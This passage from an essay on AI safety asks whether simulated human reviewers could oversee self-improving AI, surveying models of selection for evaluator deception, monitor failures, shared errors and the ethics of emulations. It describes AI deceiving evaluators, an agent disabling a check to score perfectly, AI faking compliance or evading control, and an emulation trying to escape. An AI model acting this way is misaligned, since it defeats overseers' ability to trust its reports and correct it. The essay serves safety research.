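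In this model, fitness can fall towards zero if each program designs only one successor and each successor is worse than its parent. Harris therefore adds a condition called *η-locking*, which requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, *η*, of producing a locked copy of itself that has the same fitness and only ever produces copies of itself. Harris proves that if reachable fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, *f\**, and nearly all programs end up close to it. Locked copies never get worse, and unlocked programs keep losing a share of their successors to locked copies, so the fittest locked copies eventually take over.

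Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness is bounded and changes continuously with fitness, expected usefulness converges to its value at *f\**. How much people benefit from selection by a simulator in the long run would therefore depend on how useful the designs it rates highest are. A strong correlation between approval and usefulness among ordinary designs is only weak evidence that those top-rated designs are useful. If there is no limit to how much harm a program can do, even a tiny share of catastrophic programs could outweigh everything else.

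Harris then divides fitness into two parts, genuine capability and deception of the evaluators:

f = f_C + f_D

He assumes capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If capability can add up to 10 points of fitness and deception up to 2, the highest possible fitness is 12, and a program can reach it only with the maximum of both. Locking drives average fitness to the highest reachable value, so it also drives capability and deception to their maximums.

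A small reward for deception eventually has the same effect as a large one. A locked lineage with a fitness of 12 outgrows one with a fitness of 10 by a factor of about 9,100 in 50 generations. If deception adds only 0.1 points, the factor is 1.6 after 50 generations and about 145 after 500. Locking also preserves any deceptive program that has already appeared.

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs cannot communicate, combine their code or adapt to what people do. The result also depends on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. If deceiving the evaluators took effort away from real work, the fittest program might be an honest one. But if more capable programs were better at deception, which seems at least as likely, selecting for capability could increase deception even without a separate reward for it.

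### Objective tests instead of human judgement

Harris suggests basing fitness on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. AI systems could still exploit flaws in the task, but selection would no longer favor those that deceive human evaluators.

A simulated overseer would probably not count as objective in this sense, even though it is automatic. A faithful simulation of a human reviewer would approve whatever misleads the reviewer, and an inaccurate one would also have weaknesses that the reviewer lacks. Selecting successors for the simulator's approval would still reward deception unless the simulator could detect it.

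Objective tests leave out most of what developers would want the simulator to judge. A test can show whether a successor's code runs and how quickly. It is much harder to test whether an explanation gives the real reason for a change, or whether people could still correct the system later. Automatic checks also fail when successors are selected for passing them. Lo and Zhao describe one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by disabling a check instead of fixing the problem it was meant to detect.

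Developers could combine the two by ranking successors on objective tests and using the simulator only to veto them. A successor that was more persuasive than it needed to be would then gain nothing from the excess, whereas in Harris's additive model every bit of extra deception brings more computing power. The loop would still select for passing the veto. (Harris does not consider this arrangement.)

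Harsher penalties for successors that look bad are a less promising remedy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models people who restrict AI systems they judge to be acting only for themselves. When those judgements are imperfect, selection favours genuine compliance only if penalties are moderate. Weak penalties do not deter bad behaviour, and very strong ones make faking compliance or evading control more advantageous than complying.

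### Better evaluators and changing tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models that undergo repeated alignment testing. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief is assigned one number for how good it looks on the test and another for how much good it actually does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants, and the good their beliefs actually do has no direct effect on how many they leave.

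The simplest version varies the correlation *ρ* between the two numbers and how strongly selection favours high scores. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which gives 25% for no correlation and about 10% for a correlation of 0.8. With no correlation, selection raised the share to about 35%. The final test score was between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation, so the score alone would not have revealed which populations were full of deceptive beliefs. The strength of selection mostly changed how fast a population settled, with little effect on where it ended up.

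Later versions draw beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population, though some of these may have come from the other clusters. Eicher also added mutation, which swaps some inherited beliefs for random ones. Under strong selection, mutation raised the test score from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, stronger selection slightly reduced true value.

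The last version changes the evaluation itself. One change lets the tests adapt, for instance to target common deceptive beliefs, and another gradually improves the evaluator by raising the correlation between test results and true value. The table gives the difference from a baseline with neither:

| Change | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting tests | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
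| Improving evaluator | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, with mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

The improving evaluator reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, and the full combination reduced it by 8.7 points. Eicher's explanation is that mutation produces new beliefs to select from, adapting tests maintain pressure on whatever has become common, and the improving evaluator directs that pressure at harmful beliefs. Without a better evaluator, adapting the tests may only replace one set of misleading questions with another.

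Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so the results do not show whether better evaluators and adapting tests would be enough without mutation. He also treats the lower test score under the improving evaluator as a drawback, but that score measures how aligned the models appear, and developers should expect it to fall when an evaluator stops giving credit for harmful beliefs. On that reading, the better evaluator did some good on its own.

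### Fresh verdicts and several simulators

A simulator that developers keep training on new human verdicts would be the equivalent of an improving evaluator. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the point where more optimization starts to do harm must depend on how many human comparisons went into the proxy. Developers who keep selecting successors with the same simulator may therefore reach that point unless they collect new verdicts.

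New human verdicts would be most useful on designs the simulator has just accepted, because its dangerous mistakes are among them. In the example with 202 designs, a living reviewer would have to examine only about four, whereas a small random sample of all the designs would probably miss the unsafe ones. If she caught nine out of ten unsafe designs that the simulator accepted, the chance of at least one passing both reviews would fall from 87% to 18%. If she caught only half, it would fall to 63%, which may be closer to the truth for a faithful simulator, since the designs it wrongly accepts are likely to mislead her too. To catch more, she would need more time or better evidence than the simulator had.

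Developers could not tell from rising approval when they need her. In Lo and Zhao's model of evolving agents, agents approach a mistaken target exactly as fast as they would approach the correct one, so progress looks the same to the evaluator. Real outcomes correct the mistake slowly, and most slowly when the target is nearly right. The agents choose between two actions. If the best behaviour is to choose the first with 60% probability and the evaluator's target is 40%, the population's loss halves about every four generations in the long run. If the target is 55%, halving takes about 68 generations, though the loss is also smaller to begin with.

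Several differently trained simulators could vet each successor, but the more mistakes they share, the less safety they add, as with a panel of several generations. If 0.5% of unsafe designs mislead all of them, the chance that at least one of 200 unsafe designs passes is still 63% or more. Selection makes shared mistakes matter more because designs that mislead only some of the simulators never pass.

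Chen and colleagues give a formula for how much a second judge would miss. Let *b* be the first judge's bias towards a design and *λ* the extent to which the second judge shares it, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for an identical judge. The second judge then overstates the average improvement by

λ × (average rise in b)

If selection has raised the bias by ten points and *λ* is 0.6, the second judge's scores will show six points of improvement that did not happen. Using different base models does not guarantee a low *λ*. In one study, a model learned to produce wrong answers that its own judge accepted, and judges from other model families accepted them too.

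A commenter on an alignment forum has proposed training a model against one of several methods for detecting misalignment, then checking how much worse the other methods become at detecting any remaining misbehaviour. If the other methods got much worse, a panel of simulators would add little protection.

### Keeping the simulator out of training

Developers could instead reserve the simulator for vetting finished candidates, which is the validation approach from the discussion of Clymer's chain.

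The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* starts from a case in which 90% of the available training ideas produce a misaligned AI and developers have a fairly good test for misalignment. If the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, equal numbers of each pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If developers instead trained every model until it passed, and the misaligned models learned to pass without becoming aligned, a model that passed would have only a 10% chance of being aligned.

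If developers pick training ideas at random, leave the test unchanged and take the first model that passes, the 50% figure stays the same however many candidates fail first. This gives some support to the claim in that discussion that random search would not exploit the test at all. More attempts make it more likely that a misaligned model will pass at some point, as in the 87% calculation, but they do not make any particular passing model less trustworthy.

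That protection weakens once developers learn from the failures. If they gradually move towards ideas whose misaligned models pass the test half the time, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls to about 17%. Choosing the highest-scoring model can also be worse than choosing the first to pass if the test's largest errors favour misaligned models.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to treating all training as a mistake. Almost any measure that developers train on has some correlation with alignment, and some measures are more useful for training than for testing afterwards. Developers' ability to measure alignment after training depends on what they leave out of it, so they might train with one simulator and reserve another for testing. If training raised the share of aligned candidates from 10% to 50% without affecting the reserved simulator's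 accuracy, a model that passed would have a 90% chance of being aligned. Even if half the misaligned models could now pass, the chance would be about 64%, still better than the 50% before testing. But if half the misaligned models could pass and training had left the aligned share at 10%, the chance would be about 17%.

Self-improvement makes it hard to keep any simulator in reserve, because the AI that designs the candidates can learn from the verdicts. If generation 12 reads why the simulator rejected its first three proposals, it will design the fourth partly to satisfy the simulator, even though nobody has used the simulator in training. Developers could withhold the reasons, limit proposals per generation and retire each simulator after a set number of decisions. But an honest successor would then get less help correcting its faults, and each replacement simulator would need new verdicts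 from living people.

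## Would an accurate simulation of human judgement be enough?

A simulator could copy a good reviewer accurately and still fail as an overseer. The reviewer may be wrong about the successor AI, or may judge differently as a copy running at great speed. Developers would also have to decide what they owed the copy if it was conscious, and whether its approval could replace a living person's. Conitzer raises a more basic doubt about whether the simulator adds anything that the AI does not already contain.

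### Conitzer's circularity argument

Many people at AI companies who care about safety hope to automate alignment research, so that AI can keep its successors safe when people no longer can. Conitzer thinks that fully automating it is close to a contradiction in terms. Building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right without its help. Once they start the process and step back, the combined system either is aligned with humanity or isn't. He thinks automated alignment research is better than nothing, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

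Simulated people might be an exception. If the AI could faithfully simulate human beings during the process, their reactions would arguably be further human input, even if no living person took part. An imperfect simulation would depend on a learned model of human beings, and Conitzer would expect any AI that people had tried to align to contain such a model already. On this view, adding a predictor of human verdicts to a self-improving AI only duplicates part of the AI. If the attempt at alignment went wrong, the predictor may be wrong in the same way.

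But although any unattended process will either turn out well or not, an extra component can change the odds. Suppose the starting AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned, and a separate simulator would detect 60% of such cases and stop the loop until people return. The chance of an undetected failure falls to 12%. If the simulator learned about people from the same data as the AI and detected only 10% of such cases, the chance would be 27%. Conitzer's argument is therefore most convincing when the AI and the simulator have nearly the same flaws.

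A separate simulator can also have the power to veto an AI's successor, which a model of people inside the AI lacks. The AI's own goals determine how it uses what it knows about people. A misaligned AI could predict perfectly that people would object to a successor and use that prediction to hide whatever they would object to. A simulator with a veto that made the same prediction would reject the successor. Wyeth thinks an aligned AI's model of its user might eventually become a full emulation, but even then the AI would have to act on what the emulation concluded.

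Freezing a separate simulator keeps its standards fixed, whereas the AI's internal model of people may change with each generation. Developers can also test the simulator against the living reviewer before the loop starts, which is much easier than finding the part of an AI that represents people and checking that the AI's decisions depend on it. These advantages disappear if the AI can retrain the simulator or choose all the evidence the simulator is shown. A frozen simulator also goes out of date. Conitzer notes that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them.

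Li and colleagues prove that if an AI keeps its goal in one run and drifts from it in another, but both runs leave the same complete record, a monitor that reads only the record cannot be right about both. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. The paper's example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a checker has to search the literature. This limit applies to a human reviewer as well as to a simulation of her, so both need outside evidence, such as tests that the AI didn't run and whose results it couldn't alter.

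The simulator does bring in one thing from outside the AI's record, the reviewer's own standard. Li and colleagues call the point where such information enters a system an *anchor*, and they say designers can put one in place before the system runs. They don't discuss simulated people, but a frozen simulator seems to fit their description.

People could also return from time to time, which Conitzer's argument rules out by assumption. Li and colleagues calculate how many steps a system can take between outside checks. If each step is correct with a probability of at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, and developers want every step in a stretch to be correct with a probability of at least *τ*, the longest stretch this guarantee allows is

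L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

At 98% reliability per accepted generation, a human reviewer would have to check every fifth generation to meet a 90% target. The simulator would only have to cover the generations in between, but developers would still need a trustworthy estimate of *p*.

### Errors that people share

More human input is useful only if people are right about the question. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated safety research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken verdict even if none of the AI systems doing it were scheming.

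In one imagined sequence, people and copies of Agent N study Agent N+1 and finally produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's own research.

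Some of the judgements behind this estimate are what Bowkis and colleagues call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and which people get systematically wrong. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, because it is hard to write down what makes something look like a bus, but people do it reliably. It is much harder to decide what an experiment on a weak, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a far more capable one.

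Combining several pieces of evidence is another such task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Together they look reassuring, but they may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. The overall assessment could then be far too confident, even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

To illustrate how large the mistake could be with invented numbers, suppose the initial chance of scheming is 20%, and each favourable result is three times as likely from an honest agent as from a schemer. If the ten results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.0004%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a schemer would then produce favourable results as often as an honest agent, the chance of scheming falls only to about 2.4%. That is nearly 6,000 times as high,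 and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

The papers may share errors as well as a theory, because their AI authors have the same weights and training data and their human reviewers have biases in common. A faithful simulation would reproduce those biases, and copying one reviewer many times could amplify their effect. If she makes a careless slip in 20% of cases, and the slips are independent, a majority vote among 101 copies would almost never be wrong. But on a question where her way of thinking leads her to the wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time.

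Simulated reviewers could spend a year of their own time on one assessment, read every transcript, and use software to trace which results depend on which assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues consider similar help for living reviewers, including better training, clearer interfaces and structured group deliberation, but expect it to be insufficient because human judgement is itself limited. They don't consider simulated people, who could have far more time than any living reviewer.

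More time would prevent errors caused by haste, tiredness or volume of work. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an AI researcher puts the word "scheming" in the filename of a test for scheming, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who could read every file would probably notice. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, and even a patient reviewer might not think to check for these. If simulated people did the safety research themselves, their mistakes would at least resemble human ones, which other people are better at spotting.

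A mistaken assumption that everybody shares is harder to correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A thousand simulated physicists from 1880 might have found a better theory with enough thought, but they would still have needed measurements to know that it was right. The most informative experiment on a successor AI would be to let it act where it could cause serious harm and see whether it did, but nobody can do that safely.

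The value of extra time also depends on how strange successors become. Conitzer considers AI systems that are only better versions of today's, ones that act far more widely in the physical world but still reason in terms people can understand, and ones whose concepts are beyond people. He isn't sure that humans can eventually understand everything, as some people believe. He imagines an alien with poor intuition for Newtonian mechanics that could predict the outcome of any given experiment but couldn't conceive of the wheel. A simulated reviewer might similarly check every prediction about a successor without understanding what the successor made possible.

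Developers could measure how much extra time improves a simulated overseer's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, so that the experts' answers can be used to check the results. Developers could adapt this by simulating the non-experts, giving them months of simulated time and the best available tools, and measuring how far they catch up with the experts. If the simulated non-experts kept making the same mistakes, extra time would probably not help simulated experts much in judging successors that no living expert understands.

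### Judging under unfamiliar conditions

A reviewer with a good record earned it under ordinary living and working conditions. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai shares another commenter's concern that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. He calls such weaknesses *human safety problems*.

Distribution shift may affect people's values as it does machine learning models. Those values might make sense in a small range of situations and be nearly arbitrary outside it. For example, somebody might discover that a computer game has evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if she saves it first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Most people have no reliable intuitions about this. Leaving the game on could also be wrong,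 because the computer might have supported better lives instead. An advanced successor AI could raise equally unfamiliar questions.

One reason for optimism is that people can reason explicitly, and such reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Instinct and reasoning can also check each other. If someone's grand theory implies that a whole class of people should be killed, their instincts should lead them to reject it. But instinct and reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, and a self-improvement loop that selects successors for winning the simulated overseers' approval could find arguments that satisfy both.

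Wyeth accepts that running an emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane. At that speed, a simulated reviewer who waited a day for a living colleague's answer would experience 27 years. Wyeth thinks competent developers would avoid this. He worries more about slow drift, because an emulation would need to keep studying its original just to stay familiar with her goals.

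A commenter expected a much faster copy to diverge quickly, and could imagine being horrified by a future self whose values had changed over hundreds of years. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, since people judge the change by the values they hold after it. The commenter's point matters more for an overseer, because developers chose the reviewer for her present standards. If a later version of her were satisfied with different standards, that would not show that the original reviewer would accept them.

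Developers could limit the drift by restarting the simulated overseer from the same snapshot for every review, much like the suggestion to simulate the same short period of a researcher's life repeatedly. But she would then start each review not knowing that she was a simulation, and she might not find out.

Dai asked Cohen whether an imitation might panic on realising that its memories were false, and whether imitations that managed others might develop ambitions to take over the world. Cohen answered that an accurate imitation that saw the sorts of things the real household saw would think it was a real person, and would suspect otherwise only if the real people would have done so in its place. He did not expect well-adjusted people to kill everyone, however strange their situation became.

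That is a fairly good answer about catastrophe, but a reviewer can make serious mistakes without wanting to harm anyone. The data is also a problem, because a living reviewer who reads a message saying that she is a simulation will probably take it for a joke or a test. Her response is little evidence of what she would do if the message were true and she believed it.

Another proposal is to put simulated people in a safe, familiar virtual environment, with others for company, where powerful outsiders could not manipulate them. One objection is that people in comfortable surroundings may misjudge a situation they have never experienced. The reply is that they could choose to experience it when they felt ready. But an overseer can't avoid all contact with possible manipulators, because her job is to examine the successor and the evidence other AI systems have prepared about it.

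### What developers would owe a simulated reviewer

Developers may also owe her a tolerable environment. There is little reason to think that a verdict predictor has experiences. The case is much stronger for a whole brain emulation, because it would reproduce the workings of a brain. A human imitation is harder to classify. Cohen allows that an accurate one might contain conscious entities, but says he is quite uncertain about consciousness.

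Asking the simulation whether it is conscious would not settle the matter. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving humans for possible revival, quotes a respondent who observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would, by definition, express the same enthusiasm. Likewise, a simulated reviewer would initially say whatever the original believed about whether simulations are conscious.

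Developers may therefore have to act without knowing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance, given the evidence, that it has moral interests. They argue that ordinary safety techniques, such as confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals, could seriously wrong such a system, for example by destroying it, systematically deceiving it or making it suffer.

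Their main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation built in the 2080s from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma goes through the computational equivalent of several million years of confused processing before she begins to think coherently. Her developers then secretly test her in virtual situations. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should wait until they resolve the ethical problems. They don't claim that this is impossible.

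A simulated reviewer might avoid some of what happens to Emma, particularly if the reviewer came from a scan of one person who had agreed to it. But testing her fidelity would still mean running her through many cases, some with planted faults, without telling her which were real. If developers hid from her that she was a simulation, they would be deceiving her about almost everything in her life, but if they told her, she would be working under conditions the original had never experienced. They could scan someone who had already agreed to the work, so that the copy woke up expecting it, but the copy would have to live with a decision that had very little effect on the original.

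Restarting her for each case would create a new copy for every review, and it is unclear whether ending a copy would amount to death. If she spent two days on each of 200 designs in each of 50 generations, there would be 10,000 copies with about 55 years of experience between them. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports that some proponents of emulation consider each branch a distinct person as soon as it splits off, so that ending it would be death. On another view, she would lose only two days of memories. Developers could store the copies instead of deleting them, but would then have to decide whether they owed them any more life.

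She might also refuse the work. Wyeth says he would not exploit his own emulation, but thinks an emulation that had to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over its original's life. Developers could try to remove her reluctance, but that would make her a less faithful copy, and by Bradley and Saad's account it could also wrong her. Her ability to refuse could also be valuable. If the original would resign rather than approve successors under an unsafe process, a faithful simulation should be able to stop the process.

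Her own interests could also distort her verdicts. A successor might offer to free her or keep her running after the review, and few living reviewers have had to refuse a comparable offer. Developers would have interests too. Bradley and Saad point out that emulations would be expensive to develop but cheap to run, so their owners could profit by selling the labour of many copies. One of Wyeth's commenters feared that people would keep emulations on private servers and abuse them undetected. Good treatment would therefore require outside inspection, which a company racing to improve its AI might resist.

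### Whose approval it would be

Even a willing and well-treated reviewer could offer only her own judgement. Wyeth accepts this. He doesn't believe in a single set of "human values" and supports aligning an AI only with one particular person. A commenter objected that some people are dangerous, citing a chief executive they had met who seemed almost completely amoral. Wyeth suggested emulating more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and perhaps eventually everybody, so that the others could band together against any who behaved badly.

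Choosing the reviewers carefully would create a different problem. Dai pointed out that a group selected for philosophical skill would contain unusually many atheists, and that many people would oppose it as unrepresentative. Representativeness matters less for technical questions, such as whether a successor conceals its reasoning. But if a successor could speed up medical research while explaining less of its work to people, the reviewers would be deciding how much risk everyone else should take.

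Li and colleagues separate the ability to make a judgement from the authority to set or change a goal, which depends on rules that institutions have adopted. A machine can apply an approved standard, provided that people or institutions remain the source of its authority. By that reasoning, a simulator could reject successors that broke an existing rule against hiding their reasoning, but it could not relax the rule. Accepting the terse successor to generation 7 would probably go beyond its authority, because it would change how much people could expect to check. (Li and colleagues do not apply their distinction to simulated people.)

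Even a highly accurate simulation would lack a human overseer's authority. A bank might predict with 99.9% accuracy that a customer would agree to a loan, but it couldn't treat the prediction as her agreement. Asking her gives her a chance to refuse or set conditions, and she can take responsibility for her answer. Responsibility matters to the developer too. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger false information about a discount. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A developer that blamed its simulated reviewer for approving a harmful successor could expect a similar response.

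Existing pledges and laws also call for human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which would forbid AI systems to replicate or upgrade themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". On an ordinary reading, a prediction of approval is not explicit approval, and it provides no human assistance. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively. Where the article applies, a simulator could help those people without replacing them, though whether it would cover a company's internal self-improvement loop is a separate legal question.

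A living person's signature would not be enough. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, so someone who signed whatever the simulator recommended would satisfy the wording of a pledge but not its purpose. Li and colleagues say the person signing needs adequate evidence and time, and the power to stop the system. These requirements concern approval, so a simulator could still reject successors on its own and leave living people to decide on the rest.

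The law might one day recognise an emulation as a person, and her approval might then count as human approval. But she would presumably also have the right to decline the job, and developers could no longer freeze, copy or delete her whenever the self-improvement process required it.
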